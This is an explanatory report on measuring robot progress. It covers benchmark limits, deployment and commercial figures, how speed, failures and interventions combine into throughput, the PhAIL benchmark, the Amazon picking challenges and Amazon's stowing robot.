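# Deployment and Commercial Figures as Measures of Robot Progress

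## Why measure robot progress by deployments?

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism that moves about, handles objects or positions them with a degree of autonomy. This covers welding arms on car production lines, driverless taxis and vacuum cleaners that find their own way round a flat. Manufacturers, governments and investors want to know how fast robots are improving, and they have two kinds of evidence. One is test results, which researchers get by setting robots tasks and counting the successes. The other is deployment figures, which businesses and regulators produce for their own purposes from robots in commercial or regulated use. Examples include the number of items a warehouse arm handles in an hour and the miles a driverless car covers before a person steps in.

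Observers judge progress in language models, the software behind chatbots, mainly by tests. For robots they often use deployment figures instead, largely because of shortcomings in the available tests.

### Tests that do not line up

A benchmark is a standard test that many systems take under the same conditions. In image recognition, it can be a fixed set of pictures. ImageNet holds about 14 million labelled pictures, and new programs can be tested on the same ones as older programs. Recorded data can't test robots in this way, because a robot changes the scene in front of it. The roboticist Chris Paxton points out in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* that small motion errors build up and lead to different outcomes, and that a good control program recovers from them, which no recording can test. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) add in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation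 through Stochastic Challenges* that the same program can give different results on the same physical setup. Testers therefore have to repeatedly build a scene, run the robot in it and put everything back, and each step introduces differences between tests.

The robot itself is one of the differences. Paxton notes that sensor placement, motor type and heat buildup often matter more to the outcome than the software does. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far results carry over from one robot body to another. It gave several control programs the same 100 human demonstrations of each task on a low-cost single arm, a research-grade arm, a two-armed machine and a humanoid, then ranked the programs on each robot. Agreement between the rankings was 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, so a program's rank on one robot was a poor guide to its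 rank on another. The tasks also differed between robots, so hardware alone may not account for the low agreement.

Rooms and objects also vary between tests of the same task. In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark in which a robot arm moves items from one bin to another, changing which side the camera and bin stood on shifted one program's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between that program and its closest rival. During the trials for *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test on a set of low-cost arms, the light in the room varied, operators twice reset a scene incorrectly, and an eye-drops carton and a velcro fastening wore down, which may have changed how hard the tasks were.

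Physical trials are slow, so researchers run few of them. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on robots that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements, and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. None of the 13 gave a confidence interval, the range within which the true value plausibly lies. That range is wide with so few trials. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 80%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92% (a standard 95% interval). Two papers could easily report 70% and 85% for equally capable robots. Arkhangelskiy calculates that measuring a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials.

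Repeating the same test reduces only part of the uncertainty in a robot's average score. Gläßer and colleagues write the variance of that score as (σ² + B/J) / K, where K is the number of different scenes, J the number of attempts at each task in a scene, B the chance variation between attempts, and σ² the spread in the robot's true success rate from scene to scene. As J grows, B/J shrinks towards zero, but only new scenes reduce the remaining σ²/K. A laboratory that runs one task a thousand times on one table can therefore estimate the robot's success rate there precisely, but learns little about how it would do elsewhere.

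The biggest obstacle to measuring a trend is that researchers seldom repeat a test from year to year. Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026), in *ManipulationNet*, find no widely adopted benchmark for robots that handle objects, after four decades of interest in the problem. Competitions put every team under the same conditions, but those conditions are hard to recreate afterwards. Paxton, in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, finds many robot benchmarks but few that are kept up to date. When he ran one at Meta, roughly 60 teams submitted programs, and the organisers briefly tested three of them on a real robot. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, spent three years assessing a park-cleaning robot, an underpass-cleaning robot and a library assistant with a standing panel of experts. They refined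 their measures from phase to phase, but report that direct numerical comparison across the three robots stayed limited. *RoboColosseum* may in time supply the missing record, since it already covers 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites. However, Nguyen and colleagues ran their evaluations between 17 September and 28 October 2026, too short a period to show change from year to year.

Simulation avoids many of these difficulties but is less realistic, because software reproduces contact between objects imperfectly. Simulated results are also easy to misread. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI, a university institute, compares 89.4% success on RLBench, a simulated benchmark, with success in only 12% of "real household tasks". According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, the second number comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which Paxton describes as a simulation too.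 The comparison is therefore between two sets of virtual tasks, one much harder than the other. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) calls tests on real hardware the "gold standard", but they are small, generally impossible to reproduce, and rarely public. Paxton thinks the companies with the most prominent machines have too much to lose and too little to gain by entering a common contest.

### The parts of capability

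Capability is what a robot can do, how reliably, and across how wide a range of conditions, regardless of cost. Tasks, reliability, and range of conditions can each change independently.

Speed is the easiest part of a robot's capability to see. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, while the fastest entrant a year before took more than 20 seconds. That result doesn't show whether the robot could carry a tray across a crowded room. Reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, depends heavily on what the robot has to deal with. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) cite a laundry-folding robot from the company Physical Intelligence that succeeds with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. A success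 rate therefore needs to be reported with the robot's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and objects for which it is cleared to work. The breadth of that domain is also part of capability, and Rivière and Denain regard the ability to carry a skill over to new objects and rooms as the main bottleneck in the field.

The remaining part is independence from people. An intervention is any action by a person, on site or remote, that a robot needs to continue or stay safe. For example, an owner intervenes by freeing a robot vacuum from a phone cable. Rivière and Denain describe cleaning robots from Loki Robotics that, according to the company, worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, with remote operators taking over in many unusual situations. Without the operators, the same robots would look much less reliable.

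Engineers can improve one part of a robot's capability by giving up some of another. A robot that moves slowly drops fewer things, and one that asks for help early makes fewer mistakes on its own. *Roboclock* (2026), which tested more than 30 methods on 60 time-limited manipulation tasks, treats physical competence, generalisation and quick response as distinct problems. NIST, the US standards agency, has a framework for unmanned systems that puts human independence on a separate axis from the complexity of the mission and of the environment. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different division into robustness, efficiency, safety and autonomy. Its category of efficiency includes the energy and human effort a robot consumes, and therefore cost. The definition of capability above leaves cost out so that a cheaper robot is not mistaken for a better one. *Physical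 AI* also warns that fewer interventions are not always an improvement, since withholding help that a robot needs can undermine safety.

Machines also differ in how they get their results. Fixed automation repeats programmed motions in an environment arranged for it. A vending machine, for example, turns a coil to drop a packet, and it jams if the packet was loaded askew. Adaptive autonomy is the ability to perceive and handle situations that nobody programmed in advance, as when a robot vacuum steers round a shoe that was not there yesterday. Many machines combine the two. Both can be fast and reliable, but only adaptive autonomy lets a machine widen its operating domain without people first rearranging its environment.

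### Who produces the figures

Warehouse managers record errors and units per hour, the number of items handled per hour of operation (picks per hour when the task is picking). They use units per hour to plan shifts and to compare robots with human workers. Robot vendors quote the same figure to sell machines, so they have a reason to choose an hour when the robot performed well.

Interventions matter to whoever has to supply the helpers or answer for accidents. Companies log them to find faults and decide how many staff a site needs. They can also use the log to calculate the mean time between interventions, measured in operating time. For years the California Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving during testing, so that the state could monitor experimental cars on public roads. A related measure is the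 operator ratio, the number of robots in service per remote operator on duty. Robotaxi and delivery firms track it because it affects their wage bill, and outsiders learn of it mostly from what the firms choose to disclose.

Unit counts come from trade bodies and the companies themselves. The International Federation of Robotics compiles sales of industrial robots and estimates the operational stock, the number in use at a given date, mainly so that suppliers and governments can judge the market. Companies announce fleet sizes and trip totals to investors and the press, but coverage is patchy. Stanford HAI reported about 450,000 weekly trips for Waymo, the American robotaxi company, but found no comparable public data for European operators.

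Buyers probably most want to know a robot's cost per task, which is the total cost of the operation divided by the number of tasks completed. Outsiders see this figure least, because buyers calculate it privately and sellers tend to publish savings instead. For example, the maker of Hydrus, an underwater inspection robot, claims that it cuts operating costs by up to 75% for certain tasks, according to Rivière and Denain. Neither buyers nor sellers produce these figures to measure technical progress.

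### When a firm uses a robot

Firms' decisions about whether to use robots connect deployment and commercial figures to robot capability. A simple assumption is that a firm uses a robot when a completed task costs less than the alternative and the risk is acceptable. Some firms are exceptions, running pilots at a loss to gain experience or buying a humanoid for the publicity. But the assumption explains why a good robot can go unsold while a limited one sells in millions.

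The alternative to a robot may be a human worker or a simpler machine. Rivière and Denain say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they do not consider speed the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Working those hours, a robot could take 2.5 times as long per item as a person and still match that person's output from an eight-hour shift. Rivière and Denain also expect purpose-built machines without autonomy to outperform a robot that has learned only one task. An adaptive robot can therefore lose a contract to fixed automation in any factory where the work never changes.

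Deployment works as a threshold because it depends on whether a robot costs less than a worker. Suppose a warehouse spends 20 cents for every item a worker picks, and a robot's cost per pick falls over four years from 40 cents to 30, to 22 and then to 19 as the machine becomes faster and drops less. For the first three years the warehouse orders no robots, although their cost per pick has nearly halved. In the fourth year, a small further gain leads it to order fifty. If the robot had stayed at 22 cents while rising wages pushed the cost of a human pick to 25, the warehouse would have placed the same order without any improvement in the robot.

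Risk creates a similar threshold. A robot that would save money still goes unused if a rare failure could injure a passer-by or stop a production line, but a safety fence or a regulator's permit can quickly remove that objection. Across a whole economy, deployments rise more gradually because firms face different wages and dangers, though the rise is still steeper when their thresholds are closer together.

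Deployment does not always track capability. The company Figure showed a humanoid sorting parcels on a conveyor belt for an hour, uncut, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. In their review, Rivière and Denain judged this good enough for some paid use but, as of February 2026, knew of no deployment, possibly because the robot was about four times slower than a worker. By contrast, robot vacuums and lawn mowers have grown into a market of about $10 billion with what the same review considers limited and narrow capabilities, since owners can easily tolerate mistakes such as a missed patch of carpet.

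### Two expectations

Some people argue that paid work is the hardest test a robot can face. In a laboratory, researchers choose the objects, reset the scene and decide when to stop filming. Customers do none of this, and they stop paying if the work is poor. Deployments can also test a robot on a much larger scale. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from Dyna Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the towels passed the quality check. That is ten thousand times the 20 trials that Arkhangelskiy gives as the upper end of the typical range. Field trials by Memmesheimer and colleagues give the argument some support, because more realistic settings revealed difficulties that uniform measures only partly captured.

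However, Gläßer and colleagues' formula shows a weakness in the test. Handling towels for ten clients means a huge J and a small K, so the figure gives a precise measure of reliability on uniform items in a few places but almost no information about breadth. Customers can also make the test easier. According to Rivière and Denain, warehouse picking succeeds partly because the owner can design the building around the robot.

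The opposing expectation is that a count of machines reflects economic conditions before it reflects any gain in skill. If firms buy robots when they expect to profit, sales rise with wages, fall with interest rates and jump when a supplier cuts its price. Chen and colleagues cite an International Federation of Robotics total of more than 4.3 million industrial robots worldwide, and observe that their success is concentrated in controlled factories. Rivière and Denain write that the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripts or are controlled remotely. On this view, another hundred thousand welding arms would be evidence about the car industry rather than about robot skill. Memmesheimer and colleagues likewise found, in assessing service robots, that economic viability was relevant to every other measure.

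People who treat paid work as a test of robot progress can reply that such arms are fixed automation, so there is no reason to expect their numbers to reflect adaptive autonomy. The reply is fair, but applying it requires counts that separate the two, and ISO's definition of a robot covers both.

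## How do speed, errors and interventions combine?

Records of a single robot's work avoid the problem of counting unlike machines together. The two most important records are how many items the robot handles in an hour and how often it needs help. A robot can do well on one and badly on the other, so neither is very informative until a reader knows how they combine.

### Five measures of the same work

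For a robot arm that moves items from one bin to another, a manager can record the hard-failure rate and completion fraction as well as units per hour, success rate and mean time between interventions. Many failed attempts are minor, such as when the gripper closes on air and the robot loses a few seconds trying again. A hard failure is one the robot cannot recover from without a person. It may have dropped an item on the floor, or it may request help, as Amazon's stowing robot Vulcan does with items it cannot handle. The hard-failure rate is the share of work cycles that end this way. Completion fraction is the share of the items given to the robot that it delivers within the time limit.

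A robot's attempts to finish a task can lower its success rate. *Grasp Learning* (2022), a review of how robots learn to grip, notes that a robot emptying a bin typically takes the easiest objects first, so its success rate starts high and then falls. Suppose a robot picks 19 of 20 items at the first attempt and then fails five times on the last one, for a success rate of 19 out of 24, or 79%. If engineers let it attempt only the grasps it rates as likely to work, it might skip the last item and score 100%. Either way, its completion fraction is 95% and somebody has to fetch the last item.

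Caution also takes time. The robot in *Robot Learning of Shifting Objects for Grasping in Cluttered Environments* (2019) could either grasp an object or first push it into a better position, and the researchers set the minimum estimated chance of success required for a grasp. When they required a chance above 0.8, every grasp succeeded. But picks per hour peaked at a threshold of about 0.75, where some grasps failed. Above that threshold, the extra pushing evidently took more time than it saved by preventing failed grasps.

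### What a failure costs

The usual formula for picking speed accounts only for minor failures. *Open Discussion of Robot Grasping Benchmarks, Protocols, and Metrics* (Mahler, Platt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) defines mean picks per hour as attempts per hour multiplied by the success rate. Each attempt's time is the time spent sensing, computing and moving. A robot that needs 3 seconds per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time makes 1,200 attempts and 960 picks an hour, or one pick every 3.75 seconds on average.

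That average doesn't show how the failures are spread. A robot may miss once on many different items, or it may repeat the same bad grasp on one item until somebody removes the item. *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (2020) therefore counts runs of failed picks separately.

Hard failures need a further term, which follows from adding up the time. Let t be the cycle time in seconds, including the robot's own retries, f the hard-failure rate, and r the recovery time, meaning the seconds from a hard failure until the robot is working again. On average each cycle then takes t seconds of work plus f × r seconds of stoppage, so:

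effective rate = 3600 / (t + f × r) items per hour

This rate assumes that the person who clears the fault also delivers the item. If the item is lost instead, the rate must be multiplied by (1 − f).

In a hypothetical example, Robot A takes 4.5 seconds per cycle and has a hard failure in 1% of cycles, while Robot B takes 3 seconds and has a hard failure in 4%.

| Recovery time | Robot A, items per hour | Robot B, items per hour |
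|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 800 | 1,200 |
| 10 seconds | 783 | 1,059 |
| 50 seconds | 720 | 720 |
| 90 seconds | 667 | 545 |

A brochure would probably show the top row, where B is 50% faster. With a helper who clears faults in 10 seconds, B keeps most of that lead, but at 90 seconds A is ahead. The two tie at (4.5 − 3) / (0.04 − 0.01) = 50 seconds, where the time B saves per cycle equals the extra time it loses to stoppages. A headline rate without a recovery time therefore cannot rank robots. Recovery time depends on the site as well as the machine, because a remote operator may free a gripper in seconds while a worker on the floor has to walk over, so two warehouses could test the same pair of robots and correctly choose different ones.

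The same quantities give the mean time between interventions, M, which is t / f if only hard failures require a person. M is 450 seconds for A and 75 seconds for B. The effective rate is then (3600 / t) × M / (M + r), which is the robot's speed while running multiplied by the share of time it runs. With a 90-second recovery, B is idle for more than half of each hour.

Even where B is the faster robot, it takes more of a person's time. If each recovery takes 10 seconds, B needs about 42 interventions an hour, which take seven minutes, while A needs eight, which take just over one minute. Whether B's 276 extra items an hour justify the extra help depends on what labour and machines cost.

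### Rates that leave failures out

Many published rates resemble the top row of the table. *RoboBPP* (2025), a simulated benchmark for packing boxes, calculates "theoretical" picks per hour by dividing 3,600 by the sum of decision time, movement time and a fixed 2 seconds for gripping and releasing. It adds no time for failures. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), which tests robots on simulated factory tasks, separates the rate at which products arrive from good-part throughput. A product arriving every 4 seconds gives a robot 900 opportunities an hour, while throughput is calculated from the number of successes and the time observed.

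Leaving out failed attempts can greatly change a result. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots with human corrections, reports both the average time per completed task, which excludes failures, and throughput, which includes the time spent on them. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts, completing five in 20 seconds each and failing the other five after a minute each. Its rate is 180 tasks an hour if only the time spent on completed tasks is counted, but 45 if the failures are included. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), another simulated factory benchmark, adds that timing only completed jobs can favour a control program that finishes the easier ones. It therefore reports failed jobs, timed-out jobs and jobs still open at the end of a run alongside the times.

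Robot companies have argued over which figure should replace speed. In VentureBeat's *As robotic grasping improves rivals debate the metrics of success* (2020), Peter Chen, chief executive of the picking-robot company Covariant, called mean picks per hour a "retired metric" because he thought picking at human speed was no longer hard for a robot arm. He preferred to count the mistakes per hour that need a person, much as people judged self-driving cars by how often the driver had to take over. Lael Odhner, technical chief of the rival company RightHand Robotics, agreed that removing manual work was a good first step. But he argued that customers budget a set number of cents per item, so the final measure must be total throughput, including the time spent on exceptions.

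Odhner's argument is stronger, because interventions per hour can also mislead. A robot that takes 45 seconds per item and has a hard failure on 5% of them runs for an average of 15 minutes between interventions, twice as long as robot A. Yet it fails five times as often per item and can handle at most 80 items an hour. Chen's measure is useful for comparing robots that work at similar speeds, which may be what he had in mind.

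A robot must fail very rarely to run for long without human help. Christina Gomez-Terry, vice president of operations at the warehouse-robot company Plus One Robotics, told Robotics & Automation News that unless engineers design a system from the start to run for at least an hour without human intervention, later fixes become "clunky and patchwork". An hour between interventions allows one hard failure in 800 cycles at robot A's pace and one in 1,200 at B's, so a faster robot has to be more reliable per item to run for as long. The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in warehouse deployments above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. If every failure needed a person, a robot with A's cycle time would run for seven and a half minutes between interventions at 99% reliability and for 75 minutes at 99.9%.

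### PhAIL's single curve

PhAIL, Arkhangelskiy's bin-to-bin benchmark, combines speed and failure differently, by recording how long each item takes and deriving the usual figures from those times.

The robot is a Franka FR3, a common research arm, with a two-fingered gripper and two cameras. It moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, one at a time. Arkhangelskiy tested four models, which turn camera images into movements: OpenPI from Physical Intelligence, GR00T from the chipmaker NVIDIA, SmolVLA from the software company Hugging Face, and ACT, which was trained only on PhAIL's own demonstrations. All four learned from the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of work. The analysis covers about 995 episodes, each one attempt to empty a bin. In 396 of these, a person drove the same arm remotely to provide a human reference. A scheduler picked the model at random, and the operator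 who set out the items did not know which one was running.

The method starts from the time between one successful placement and the next. F(t) is the share of items that the robot placed within t seconds. If an item falls outside both bins, or the operator has to press the safety stop, the item counts as taking infinitely long, so the curve of F rises from zero but levels off below 100%. A timeout is treated differently because it shows only that the item needed longer than the time allowed. Positronic Robotics' *How do you know if you're making progress?* explains that the speed of the rise shows how fast the robot is, and the height of the plateau shows how reliable it is.

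Arkhangelskiy can then read the standard figures off the curve:

- The success rate at a time limit is the height of the curve there, so a robot's 30-second success rate is F(30).
- The average time per item, m, is the area between the curve and the 100% line up to a cut-off τ. An item that never arrives counts as τ seconds.
- Units per hour is proportional to 1 / m.
- Mean time between failures or assists is m / (1 − F(τ)), the average time per item divided by the share of items still missing at the cut-off.
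- Human-Relative Throughput is the person's m divided by the robot's m, calculated for each object and then averaged over the four objects. A score of 100% means the robot matches a person driving the same arm.

With the cut-off at 240 seconds, the person averaged 10.5 seconds per item and the best models about 77, roughly seven times as long. OpenPI scored 13.8% in Human-Relative Throughput, GR00T 13.3%, ACT 10.5% and SmolVLA 6.4%. The plausible ranges were 12.2% to 15.7% for OpenPI and 12.0% to 15.2% for GR00T, so the data do not show which of the two has the higher throughput. Arkhangelskiy estimates that telling them apart would take about 45 episodes per model and object, and he had about 35.

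A robot's score relative to a human depends as much on the human baseline as on the robot's own speed. *Introducing PhAIL*, Positronic Robotics' launch post from March 2026, reported 1,331 units per hour for a person working by hand, 330 for a person operating the robot arm remotely and 64 for the best model. The post therefore put the best model at 5% of human throughput, but the model reached 19% of the remote operator's throughput. Remote operation is slow because the person has to work through the robot's gripper and cameras, so a score relative to it mostly reflects the quality of the control program. A warehouse choosing between a robot and a worker needs the 5% figure, which compares the robot with a person working by hand.

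### How one set of runs gives different winners

Arkhangelskiy scored the same recordings in four ways. SmolVLA was clearly the weakest model, but the order of the other three depended on the measure.

| Model | Placed within 30 seconds | Average time per item | Human-Relative Throughput | Chance of beating the person on an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 51% | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| OpenPI | 47% | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 10.0% |
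| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 13.4% |

ACT comes first in the last column because its curve rises early and then falls behind. The person is so quick that only a model's fastest placements can beat them, and ACT made more of those. Over a longer period, its misses pull it down to third. GR00T and OpenPI swap places because the average time pools all the items, while Human-Relative Throughput gives each object equal weight. The gap between them is so small that the swap is probably noise.

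The cut-off can also change which robot ranks higher. If every successful cycle takes exactly t seconds, robots A and B from the earlier example swap places as the cut-off rises. With a cut-off of 30 seconds, each hard failure counts as 30 seconds, and B scores 882 units per hour against 757 for A. With a cut-off of 240 seconds, A scores 525 and B scores 288. The cut-off takes the place of recovery time in the effective-rate formula, but the benchmark's designer chooses it instead of measuring it in a warehouse.

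A longer time limit per episode lowers PhAIL's units per hour and raises its mean time between failures, even if the robots behave the same way. The launch post reports 4.0 minutes between failures or assists for OpenPI, but a typical episode had eight items and a four-minute limit, so the figure may reflect that limit as much as the robot's performance.

Arkhangelskiy proposes comparing whole curves. His test measures the largest vertical gap between two models' curves for each object and averages the gaps. With 25 to 30 episodes per object, it could distinguish ACT from each of the two leading models, while success rates at a fixed time limit could not. But the test shows only that two models differ. Where their curves cross, a buyer still has to decide whether faster placements or fewer failures matter more.

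PhAIL also leaves out much of what an operations manager would count. Its clock runs only during an episode, so it excludes the time an operator spends refilling the bins or recovering from a safety stop. Arkhangelskiy acknowledges that the benchmark covers only one arm, one task and four objects, all of which appeared in training, and that the one person who checked the videos could recognise the models by how they moved. He also trained each model with its default settings, and says that tuning them individually could change the ranking.

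Arkhangelskiy has a commercial interest in the subject. Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* names him as the company's founder, and he trained the four models with the company's software. He has published the training data and a recording of every run, so rival developers can check the scores.

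## What do warehouse picking figures show?

Most published rates for warehouse robot arms are for picking, which means taking an item out of storage to fill an order, or stowing, which means putting new stock into storage. PhAIL compared models using the same arm, task and objects. Published warehouse rates come from robots that differ in all three, so two rates in the same unit can be for very different work.

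### Amazon's challenges, 2015 to 2017

Amazon's yearly picking contest came close to giving researchers a common test. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the first contest, held in Seattle in 2015. Each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve listed items from a shelf unit without human help. The teams knew the 25 possible products beforehand, and the organisers packed the bins far more loosely than a real warehouse does. The winner, from the Technische Universität Berlin, delivered ten correct items and one wrong one, a rate of 30 correct items an hour. The other 25 teams delivered 26 correct items between them.

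Correll and colleagues put a person's rate at about 400 items an hour on a harder version of the job, and give the best robot a failure rate of 16%. That is probably the share of the twelve items it left behind, since two out of twelve is about 17%. *Open Discussion of Robot Grasping Benchmarks, Protocols, and Metrics* restates the figure as a success rate of 84%, but it also uses "success rate" for the share of grasps that work. It therefore seems to treat the share of items picked as a measure of grasping.

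For the 2016 challenge, Amazon filled the bins more tightly, cut the time to 15 minutes and added a stowing task. A team from Delft won both parts, as Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016) report in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*. Their robot picked 9 of 12 items in 14 minutes 45 seconds, or 37 an hour, and stowed 11 of 12 in 7 minutes 10 seconds, or 92 an hour. It therefore stowed two and a half times as fast as it picked. When stowing, it could start with whatever lay on top of the pile and push items into the shelf along precomputed paths, whereas picking required it to find a particular item that might be behind others.

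Hernandez and colleagues calculate that the average picking score of the ten best teams rose by 38% from 2015 to 2016, but the winning score fell from 148 out of a possible 190 to 105 out of 185. Harder bins could explain the lower winning score, and the higher average may be due in large part to how badly most teams did in 2015.

In 2017 Amazon let the teams build their own storage and showed them half of the items only 45 minutes before each run. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning robot, which moved along straight rails instead of swinging a jointed arm. In the final it stowed 14 items and picked 9 in 27 minutes. It made 52 grasp attempts in that time, of which 33 lifted an item. Some of the lifts only moved an item out of the way or held it up for identification. The robot's hourly rate was therefore 116 counting attempts, 73 counting successful lifts,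 or 51 counting items put where they belonged.

Morrison and colleagues give Cartman's speed as "about 120 picks/hour" and compare it with a human rate of 400, but Cartman's figure includes failed attempts. In a longer test, the robot made 863 attempts in 7.2 hours and succeeded in 622, or 86 an hour. It needed human help 11 times, about once every 40 minutes. The researchers left out a wire-mesh cup that Cartman could not grasp when the cup lay on its side. Among the 17 items they kept, a pair of scissors accounted for 40% of the failed grasps, so dropping that item too would have noticeably improved the result.

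Speed was also a poor guide to who won. In the final, the MIT-Princeton team made an attempt every 25 seconds and incurred no penalties, but came fifth of eight on points. Cartman, which made an attempt every 30 seconds, was the only robot to find and pick every item available to it in the last stage.

### Laboratory rates

Many grasping researchers report mean picks per hour, which doesn't require the robot to find a particular item, as the contest did. *Open Discussion of Robot Grasping Benchmarks, Protocols, and Metrics* gives a rate of 400 to 600 picks an hour for warehouse workers. It recommends that researchers publish the arm, gripper, sensors, objects, lighting and number of trials along with any rate.

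Results for Dex-Net 4.0, a grasping system from the University of California, Berkeley, vary with the objects and the test setup. According to *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking*, it makes more than 300 picks an hour on ordinary objects it has not seen before, and more than 95% of its grasps succeed. On objects that its developers chose for their difficulty, reliability can fall to 63%. *Domain-Independent Disperse and Pick method for Robotic Grasping* (2023) reports 144 picks an hour from a separate test that ran part of the system on other equipment.

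The researchers used only the part that controls a two-fingered gripper, while the original robot also had a suction cup. But most of the gap between 144 and 300 picks an hour probably comes from the pace of the equipment. With 80% of grasps succeeding, 144 picks an hour means 180 attempts, or one every 20 seconds. Even a perfect grasping program would have reached only about 180 picks an hour on that robot. The six programs tested on this equipment ranged from 131 to 159, so the laboratory affected the result more than the program did.

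The definition of a pick can also have a large effect on the reported rate. *Learning a Generative Transition Model for Uncertainty-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2021) reports a standard two-minute test in which a robot moves small cubes from one bin to another. The robot moved 384 cubes an hour when it took them one at a time and 612 when it could grab several at once. Its grasp success rate hardly changed (97% and 96%), so the 59% increase came from counting cubes instead of grasps. The rate rose to 702 when the robot predicted how the pile would look after each grasp and took fewer pictures of it. That gain came from saving time, but all three rates come from two-minute runs with identical cubes.

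*Pickalo* (2026), a low-cost system for factory bins, reached between 578 and 616 picks an hour on three types of industrial part, near or slightly above the top of the human range. The researchers ran it for 1,000 cycles and counted a pick whenever the part reached the target bin, whichever way up it landed. The robot was slowest with the part it gripped most reliably (98.8%), partly because it found no safe grasp in 4.2% of cycles and stopped.

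Company executives have claimed higher rates. Peter Yu of XYZ Robotics told VentureBeat for a 2020 article that his company's robots made 900 picks an hour on varied items, and Peter Chen of Covariant said rates could reach 900 to 1,200. Yu recommended timing the robots at a customer's site, because speed varies with the size and weight of the items.

### Amazon's stowing robot

In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) did roughly what Yu recommends. They work for Amazon, which has an interest in the result, but they report their failures in detail.

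Amazon keeps its stock in fabric cabinets, which mobile robots carry to workstations. Elastic bands across the front of each bin stop the goods from falling out, and workers push items past those bands more than 14 billion times a year. Amazon's engineers designed a different robot to do this work for 80% of the items in a warehouse, at 300 items an hour for more than 20 hours a day.

A person first lifts each item out of a plastic box, checks it for damage and rejects anything the robot should not handle, such as liquids. A conveyor takes the accepted items to one of three robot cells, each of which stores up to 32 of them. When a cabinet arrives, cameras photograph it through the bands, and software estimates how much room each bin has and chooses an item to fit. A machine then pulls the bands aside while a robot arm brings the item, held between two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts.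 If the bin is crowded, the arm first slides in a thin metal plank and sweeps the contents to one side. The belts then feed the item into the gap.

The robots have stowed more than 500,000 items. In March 2025 they averaged 224 an hour, 92% of the 243 averaged by people working on the same floor. Hudson and colleagues made the comparison on one floor because the rate depends on which goods arrive and how full the cabinets are.

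The match is still not exact. Items that the robots could not handle had been removed, which probably made their job easier. But Amazon also gives the robots priority on the high shelves, where people slow down to climb a stepladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that using robots only for the top rows would speed up the human workers by 4.5%, so how a warehouse divides the work can also change the human baseline.

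Observers classified the outcome of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85,859 | None |
| Item not inserted, but still in the gripper | 9,311 | Lost time |
| Item fell to the floor | 3,767 | A person has to deal with it |
| Item damaged | 244 | A person has to deal with it |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 819 | May cause trouble when the cabinet moves |

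Attempts in crowded bins failed far more often than the rest. The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts when it could put an item into free space. It had to sweep the contents aside in a fifth of attempts, and 67% of those succeeded. Bands that did not open fully were the leading cause of falls.

The timings show how far a robot's actual rate can fall below its best speed. A successful insertion into free space takes 10.9 seconds, or 331 an hour. Based on average times, all 100,000 attempts, including sweeps and failures, took about 336 hours, which works out to 255 successful stows an hour. The robot stows about eight items in each cabinet and takes about six seconds to change cabinets, which lowers the rate to roughly 240. The rest of the drop to 224 may come from stoppages and from cabinets with no room for any waiting item, each of which wastes at least 12 seconds. This reconstruction is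 rough because the attempts and the March average may cover different weeks.

Units per hour barely reflect dropped items. In free-space insertions, cycles that ended in a defect averaged 10.2 seconds, less than successful ones, so the robot evidently moved on and left someone else to clean up. At the March rate, each cell would drop or damage about ten items an hour. Hudson and colleagues consider these errors a bigger obstacle to wider use than speed.

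### What better software added

Hudson and colleagues also measured how much the robot gained from better decisions about which item to put where. Their original program ranked each type of movement by how often it had worked in the past. A newer one uses models trained on earlier attempts to predict the chance of success for each combination of item, bin and movement. It then estimates the hourly rate that would follow:

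expected rate = p × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N / (T + t₀)

Here p is the chance of success, N is the number of items stowed so far in the period, and T is the time taken so far. A success would take t₁ and a failure t₀. The robot takes bigger risks when its recent rate is low, because a wasted cycle then lowers the rate by less. The formula treats all failures that take the same time as equal, whether the item falls on the floor or stays in the gripper. A program that maximises units per hour in this way could improve the published figure while creating more work for people.

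Hudson and colleagues compared the programs by randomly assigning each arriving cabinet in a single cell to one or the other. The original program averaged 307.6 items an hour over 695 cabinets, and the newer one averaged 326 over 227. They describe the gain as about 7%, although these averages differ by 6%. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008), and random assignment makes easier cabinets an unlikely explanation.

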